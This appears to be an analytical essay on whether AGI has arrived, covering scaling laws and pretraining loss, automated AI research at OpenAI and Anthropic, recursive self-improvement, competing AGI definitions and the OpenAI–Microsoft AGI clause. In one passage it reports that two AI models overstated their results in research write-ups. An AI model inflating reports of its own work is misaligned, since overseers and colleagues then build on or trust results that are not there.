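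Tests of physical reasoning on video give mixed results. When Assran and colleagues attached V-JEPA 2 to a language model, the combination scored 84% on PerceptionTest, a video question-answering test, but 44.5% on MVP. MVP uses pairs of very similar videos, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly about both, which makes guessing and shortcuts less useful. Both scores were leading results in 2025 for models of about 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the far larger models of late 2026.

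### Intelligence, data or hardware

Paralysis doesn't remove a person's general intelligence. Similarly, a robot's poor performance is weak evidence against the intelligence of the model controlling it, unless the robot performs poorly because the model can't predict what will happen.

Hardware explains less of robots' failures at physical tasks than one might expect. People collect much of the training data for robot arms by operating them remotely, so the arms can do those tasks under human control. In Figure's comparison, success rose sixfold on identical hardware.

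Data explains much more. RoboJEPA's 6,692 hours of action data equal about 18 months of a child's waking experience, at 12 hours a day. Figure says it now collects about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, it would match RoboJEPA's total in a little over three hours, although recordings of people don't include a robot's motor commands.

But a shortage of data only partly excuses the robots' failures, because needing so much data is itself a weakness. π0.5 could pick up objects and place them in 53% of attempts, yet it never succeeded when told to lift one. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. A person who can put a cup on a shelf doesn't need examples of lifting a cup. This failure shows that π0.5 lacks generality, but it is weak evidence about whether Astra can reason about law or chemistry.

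*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves mathematically that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Roughly, the proof gives the agent a choice between two goals, such as having a door jam at most 30 times in 100 tries or having it jam more often. The agent's choice shows which outcome it predicts is more likely, and varying the number 30 reveals its estimate of how often the door jams. The error in such estimates shrinks with the square root of the length of the goals, so goals four times as long halve it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything, though the estimates are less accurate for random agents.

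The theorem supports only part of LeCun's position. It applies to whatever environment the agent is good at, so an agent that handles any task on a computer must be able to predict how files and websites will behave, but perhaps not how a cup will fall. It also doesn't require the world model to be a separate module or to be learned from video.

### Definitions that leave out physical tasks

Several of the companies' definitions don't require a robot. Musk's and Amodei's cover work done on a computer, and Z.ai's and the DeepMind Institute's cover cognitive ability, which normally excludes manual skill. The ten-part score of Hendrycks and colleagues also gives no points for movement or touch.

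OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by its performance at "most" economically valuable work, with no exception for physical work such as cooking, nursing and construction. An AI without a body could still meet this definition if most work, measured by value, can be done at a computer, but the Charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suleyman's definition for Microsoft, matching people at all tasks, would include physical work such as plumbing if he means "all" literally.

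Google's position is less clear. Despite the institute's definition, Google's *Project Genie* says building AGI requires systems that can cope with the diversity of the real world. This could mean that AGI must be able to act in that world, or only that learning about the world is the best way to build AGI.

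## Could scaling and automated research close the remaining gaps?

Most of the largest AI companies hope to close the remaining gaps by scaling and by having AI systems do a growing share of the research. Scaling means improving a model with more computing power, data and parameters while keeping broadly the same method. Genewein and colleagues count both approaches among their four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Companies are already using all four to pursue AGI, and the obstacles that could slow progress after AGI, such as a shortage of good training data, could also delay its arrival.

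### What more computing power buys

Researchers track pretraining by measuring how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, a number called the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that word given the first three. The model's overall loss is the average over the whole test. A model that gave every correct word a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each a 37% chance would have a loss of about 1.

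Extra computing power lowers the loss by less each time. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the pattern with a formula that became standard:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The estimated values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data need about a hundred times the computation.

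| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computation | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 | – |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each hundredfold increase improves the loss by about half as much as the one before.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms get the same result with a third of the computation. At that rate, the industry moves down one row of the table every two years. The growth in spending is the hardest part to sustain, because five years of it would make budgets almost a hundred times as large.

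A small improvement in loss can still matter a lot. If a model's loss falls by 0.15, the typical correct token becomes 16% more likely, and a correct passage of 100 tokens becomes about 3 million times more likely. Nobody has a reliable formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a tenfold increase in computing power every year would produce steady progress in what AI can do, exponential progress, or something in between.

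### Why many researchers doubted scaling

In late 2024, headlines said scaling was dead because companies were reportedly getting too little from ever-larger pretraining runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the disappointing release of OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 model in February 2025 seemed to support that claim.

The next month, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

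A researcher could answer "unlikely" and still believe that larger models would keep improving and that AGI would arrive by 2030, if they also thought AGI would take a new idea. The result therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of researchers dismissed AGI or thought scaling had stopped working, though people sometimes cite it that way. Hassabis, who runs one of the companies doing the scaling, gives even odds that one or two big ideas are missing.

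The phrase "current approaches" was also vague. Models that reason at length before answering were only a few months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether to count them. This vagueness also means that Astra's success doesn't refute the 76%, because a doubter can reply that companies changed their approach by adding far more reinforcement learning, and that this was one of the missing ideas.

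### OpenAI's sudden improvement

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on very large amounts of data. To support this, he published the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onward on part of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The probability that OpenAI's models assign to the typical correct token has risen from 37% to 47%, and would reach about 50% in that range.

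In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The acceleration is surprising because, under the standard formula, steady growth in computing power should bring smaller improvements over time.

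*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had plenty of computing power it hadn't yet used for pretraining and could catch up in a few quick steps.

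The figures fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The old rate was slow partly because OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

The way progress was measured may partly explain the shape of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that there is little test data, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the newer models use longer ones, an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made after GPT-4 and make the later jump look sharper.

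Catching up probably explains a good part of the jump, since it fits the timing and doesn't require an unannounced discovery. If so, the rate of improvement should fall again once OpenAI has caught up. But Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Either way, the headlines of 2024 were wrong about pretraining, as Raschka had been arguing. Raschka would still like to see the losses plotted against computation instead of dates, which would help separate the improvement OpenAI got from better methods from the improvement it got by using more computation.

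### What the loss leaves out

Two models can have the same pretraining loss and very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this later stage doesn't affect pretraining loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. Anthropic's loss also falls over time, but losses are hard to compare between companies because their data and tokens differ.

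Loss can also improve without a matching jump in measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indexes stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend. As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output.

In the ten-part scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories or avoiding made-up facts. If the loss barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, this comparison mainly tested what reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could do, so it is only weak evidence that scaling doesn't help with either problem. The scores were published before the larger pretraining runs of 2026 and don't cover them.

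Reinforcement learning is also limited by the need to score the model's attempts. The research group Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't been training models for such conditions.

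Good judgment is even harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests, which include tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These abilities may still improve as models get better at prediction in general, but developers can't train them as directly as they train mathematical ability.

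### Where the training data will come from

The standard formula treats all tokens as equal, but better text can replace a lot of computing power. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Six years of better data cut the computation needed for a given score to one-twelfth, while better designs cut it to a little over a quarter.

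This suggests that a shortage of good text would be a serious obstacle. Companies can't produce a second internet, and there is a limit to how many times they can filter the existing one. They also train on text written by models, but Patel and Han didn't test how well that works. Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for large models, which have room to learn from both mediocre and good text. Their measure also doesn't count the much larger training runs that better designs made possible.

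Improving data may also be unusually easy to automate, because an AI agent can train a model on each version of the data and compare the results. Patel and Han cite a remark by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much of the past progress consisted of changes that could be tested this way.

### How much research OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026), which it published that month, defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said it had reached the goal.

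OpenAI's best-known figure on automated research is that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in its research organization. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as "more than three days of research output". But the figure measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spent eight hours on a hopeless approach would count as a full day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science.

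The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had grown too. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI said people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

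OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents' success rate without help on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

Doubling in seven months is fast, but the rate depends on which tasks people give the agents. The figures understate progress if researchers assigned harder problems as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail. In the September data, an AI classifier classified tasks as successful or not, and OpenAI left out those the classifier couldn't label.

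The September claim and the November figure are compatible, because a research intern works "under human direction" and may need help. But an assistant that fails more than half the time when given an afternoon's work to do alone is far from able to run a project.

One route is to run more agents at once, which Genewein and colleagues call a multi-agent collective. This is becoming more practical as computing costs fall. They estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls about fourfold a year, so a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Today's abilities would become very cheap even if nobody closed another gap. But a thousand copies of a model may share the same blind spot, in which case running them all would help little.

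### Can agents invent a method?

Most of OpenAI's measures concern work that people have already defined. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a more demanding test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent methods.

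Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) when they gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

These tests covered only one training method and two research questions, and companies have released stronger models since. Even so, the tests come closer than agent-workdays to measuring what an automated AI researcher would have to do. They also complicate the idea that AI does well whenever a computer can check the answer, since Epoch AI's task had a measurable result. The difference from mathematics may be how long each check takes, because a program can verify many proofs in the time it takes to train one model. When checks are slow, a researcher can run only a few experiments and has to choose them well.

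The inflated write-ups are an example of poor self-knowledge, one of the gaps that automated research would have to close. If an agent reports a small gain as a large one, other agents may spend weeks building on it, or a person has to check everything.

### The slowest part of the work

Suppose AI makes 80% of research ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 8 days for the faster part and 20 for the rest, so it would be about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

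| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed if that share is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

In the 28-day project, the part that AI didn't speed up takes 71% of the time. OpenAI's September report predicts that the least automatable tasks will likewise take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may become one too.

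The arithmetic can be too pessimistic, because researchers can respond to faster programming by choosing projects that need a lot of it and fewer slow steps. It can also be too optimistic, because if agents write experiments ten times faster without a matching increase in chips to run them on, the queue for machines may get longer. Waiting for experiments, which was part of the slow 20%, would then take even more time than before.

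### Anthropic's doubled pace

How fast the models improve is a better measure than hours or tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), conducted by outsiders with unusually deep access, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. According to the summary of its main conclusion in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

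If AI made some tasks ten times faster and didn't speed up the rest, it would have to cover about 56% of the work to double the overall pace. That seems plausible given how much of the work is programming. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

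The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), proposes an explanation for the faster progress that doesn't involve AI agents. OpenAI's rate of progress on a broad index of capability roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's rate of progress also doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have done so later simply because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

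A late change of training method should produce one jump followed by steady progress at the new pace, whereas if agents are responsible and keep improving, the pace should keep rising. Nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after Anthropic's jump, but that line covers only about a year of sparse data. Both causes could be contributing. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, so METR's view deserves more weight than the public data alone would support.

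Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, largely accepts METR's estimate. She works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

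### Does the loop keep getting faster?

Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The cycle doesn't necessarily accelerate. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast, and each later model multiplies the speed by 1.5 again.

- If every model takes the same amount of work, the second takes 8 months and the third 5.3. The times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of models would fit into 36 months.
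- If each model takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, every one takes 12 months.
- If each takes twice as much work, the second takes 16 months and the third 21.

The dispute is about whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. If it does, the result is what Genewein and colleagues call hyperbolic growth, which in theory reaches infinity in finite time. They expect physical and other limits to make any real growth level off long before then, but say nobody knows when.

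Progress in computer chips resembles the second case. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) cites an estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson, who studies these scenarios at the research organization Forethought, thinks METR's findings strengthen all three steps, especially the first, because a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models seems to have produced a lot of extra labor.

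The second step remains the weakest because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in its training computation, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labor is nearly useless without extra chips. Research could still hit a limit at, say, several times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only at a scale no company has reached, so agents couldn't discover them with small experiments. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months but wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

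Davidson concludes that an accelerating loop is more likely than he used to think but "far from inevitable". His conclusion seems more reasonable than Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive. One doubling, with a disputed cause, is too little data to tell the three cases apart.

### Which gaps suit these methods

Lasting learning is a promising target for automated research. A program can train a model on new facts and then test whether it still answers questions about old ones correctly, so agents could compare many training methods without human judges. Agents inside the companies could also try the methods on the largest models, which outside researchers can't do. More pretraining alone won't close this gap as long as companies freeze the weights before release.

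Developers can also measure a model's self-knowledge and reward the model for withdrawing its wrong answers. An agent could look for ways to carry what a model learns about its limits in one subject over to others, but people would have to check the agent's claims of success with particular care.

Research on physical skills is slower because a real robot arm moves no faster when an AI runs the experiment. Simulators help only if their physics is accurate. The RoboJEPA results suggest that new methods would help more than larger models. Agents could test many of these methods on recorded data before anyone tries them on a robot.

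Judgment about what to study may be the last research skill to improve in AI systems. Prediction scores and automatic checkers are poor measures of whether a research question was worth asking, and finding out may take years. OpenAI's researchers still make most decisions about what to study. An automated AI researcher would eventually have to make some of them, so the companies can't rely on automated research to develop this judgment before they need it.

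## Has AGI already been reached?

Some people in the industry think AGI has already been reached despite these gaps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested this at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said so outright three days later.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). His main reason was that Astra can operate a computer the way a person does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying that, until now, agents had to wait for people to write connectors to other software. A model that can use a screen and keyboard doesn't need them, so it can do a wider range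 of work. Brockman once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that he now thinks it came piece by piece.

Brockman stopped short of formally declaring that AGI had been reached. When a reporter asked him to do so, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler cites The New Stack's report of this exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Sam Altman had said much the same on a podcast shortly before the launch, but added that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

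Huang's post said "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data center, who had called its Texas site "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

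Huang had already declared AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman's test was whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it could, but Fortune (2026) quotes him as adding, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He had in mind something like a briefly popular app. He put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World.

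Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for extreme caution in an essay published on the same day as Huang's September post. He argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The two men's positions are compatible, since the arrival of AGI would be a good reason for caution, although The Next Web presents them as opposing views of the same model.

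### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". But Marcus said Astra itself looked impressive, in a post quoted by gleem in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, and Astra writes them.

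Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized the definitions of AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", the wording Brockman used at the launch. Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a reason to withhold judgment rather than to conclude that Astra isn't AGI.

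Marcus and former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage have tried to make the standard concrete with a list of ten tests. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, mentions three: writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, complains that several of the ten requirements look more like superintelligence. It is right about at least the screenplay, because very few people could write one that good, and a machine could fail that test and still match nearly everyone alive.

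Forrester says Astra has reached "competent AGI", the first of four stages it set out in 2025. That standard seems too low, because a system at this stage works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general".

### Did AGI arrive with language models?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google would date AGI's arrival to years before Astra. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI had arrived because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language may be "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

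People can reason without language. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. They can also now use other software to make up for their weaknesses.

His argument is about breadth, and Morris and colleagues agree with him on that point. Their grid classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as general, though only about as good as an unskilled person. The remaining dispute is whether "AGI" should mean a general system or one that also performs as well as people. The companies clearly mean the latter, because they were still trying to build AGI after 2023.

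Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the entire internet. He expects such a system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard, so it can't be a requirement for matching humans. His objection to the amount of training text is stronger, because people learn from far less.

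Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. That is a weak reason to deny that Astra is human-level. He also objects that it lacks a creative spark, which does count against it under any definition of AGI that includes invention.

### The economic definition

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) comes closer to testing this than most benchmarks. AI agents attempt real, paid freelance projects, and evaluators compare the results with a human professional's work. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

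In October 2025, the best agent met the professional standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. The same table gives about 21% for Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang were praising. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it also lists its own Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21%.

Even a high score on the index wouldn't establish AGI in the Charter's sense. The index counts a tie with the professional as a success, while the Charter's definition requires AI to "outperform" humans. The index also leaves out physical work and most of what employees do between projects, such as dealing with colleagues, looking after customers for years and deciding which projects to start. If half of all paid work, by value, consisted of remote tasks like those in the index, an AI that did 41% of them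 to a professional standard would cover about 21% of all paid work, and one with a perfect score would cover half.

The index may also understate what AI is worth, because it leaves out price and speed. A client might accept a slightly worse design that costs a hundredth as much. But somebody has to check which results are good enough, and that takes time. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to supervise it for three hours.

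Halperin also looks for signs of AGI in financial markets. Faster growth should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth, so if investors expected AI to bring 10% annual growth, real rates should be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra's release barely moved them. Halperin cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases.

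This is evidence about what investors expect, and they could be wrong. AGI could also exist for some time before businesses reorganized around it. The freelance results are more direct evidence, and they show that AI hasn't met the Charter's definition, although it has moved toward it very quickly. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI left one of its own tests of economic work out of the Astra launch, which is odd because the company defines AGI by such work.

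### The cognitive definitions

The DeepMind Institute's definition of AGI, the strictest cognitive one, requires a system to have every cognitive capability of the human brain. Under that definition, Walsh needs only one suitable failure to win his bet. Two weeks after Astra's launch, the institute's directors conceded that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, so by their own account AGI has not been reached.

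Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, require a score of 100% for AGI. The latest score they have published is 57%, for GPT-5. Astra would surely do better, but if it still got no points for storing long-term memories, it could score at most 90%. Graders would have to decide whether notes saved by a harness count as memory.

The claim is much more plausible under the standard of Genewein and colleagues, which is the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. The best models probably beat the median adult at mathematics, programming, translation, exams in most subjects and unfamiliar puzzle games. The Remote Labor Index doesn't count against them here, because it compares them with professionals, and a typical adult would fail most of its projects too. Models are weaker at remembering what happened last month and noticing their own mistakes. Today's best systems arguably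 meet this standard on tasks that take an afternoon, but there is little evidence that they meet it on work that lasts months.

### The learning-based definitions

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the strongest evidence on this view that AGI has been reached, since it learned most of the unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the people who finished them. Walsh told Information Age that the test covers only a specific part of intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems and adapt efficiently. He doubts there will ever be a single test for general intelligence.

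Shanahan's version requires AI that can learn as wide a variety of tasks as a person, and small games with fixed rules are too narrow to show that. Chollet's formula also counts a system's earlier training against it, and Bach's complaint about the internet applies here. Astra has matched people at learning one kind of task quickly, but not at building on what they learn over many years.

Goertzel and Pennachin's book set a less demanding standard for AGI. Astra arguably meets most of its criteria, such as solving problems that were unknown when the system was created, though Goertzel himself isn't persuaded.

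### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, part of the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI wanted Microsoft's money to pay for computing power but didn't want to give a company control of AGI, so in 2019 it offered to license only "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from then on.

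| Terms | How the companies would determine AGI | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public account, 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board decides | Microsoft's licenses don't cover it |
| Reported agreement, 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | OpenAI can limit Microsoft's access to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights and access to research methods; revenue sharing ends |
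| April 2026 | No test | Nothing in the published terms |

The board's six members would have had to apply the Charter's definition to a real product, with billions of dollars at stake. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board such a specific decision was unusual but legal. He foresaw a "big dispute" if OpenAI's mission conflicted with Microsoft's interest in profit.

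The profit test was easier to measure, but it had little to do with intelligence. A successful advertising system could have passed it without being general. The threshold may also have risen over time. A Microsoft memo from January 2023, described by California Insider, set a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment, rising by 20% a year from 2025, plus inflation. If the AGI test followed that target, the standard for AGI would have doubled in about four years for purely financial reasons.

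By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft openly disagreed about AGI. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* reports that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called such self-declared milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration because OpenAI alone could make it (Fortune, 2025).

The October 2025 agreement took that power away by requiring an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). It also made a declaration matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and its access to research methods would end by 2030 at the latest. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no published criteria for the panel and no indication of who would sit on it. In February 2026, Microsoft and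 OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the condition. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read this as the end of the AGI clause, and Brockman's answer in September confirmed it.

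OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI condition in their agreement with fixed dates and a cap, which they can apply without defining intelligence. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI at Astra's launch would have gone to the panel and could have ended the revenue-sharing agreement. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without changing what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

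## How precise and how accurate are the companies' dates?

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped AGI from their contract, which spared them from having to determine when it arrives. Governments, investors and workers who plan around the companies' public dates still have that problem, because most of these dates are too vague to tell whether they have been missed.

### What a usable date needs

A usable date needs a defined event, a probability and a way to check the outcome. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain at an airport on Saturday has all three. Rain is easy to recognize, people can tell from the percentage how surprised to be if it stays dry, and the airport's weather station records whether it rained. For AI, a usable date also needs conditions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that a conditional forecast estimates one event on the assumption of another, such as the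 chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. An AI company could likewise give a date that holds only if no government orders a pause.

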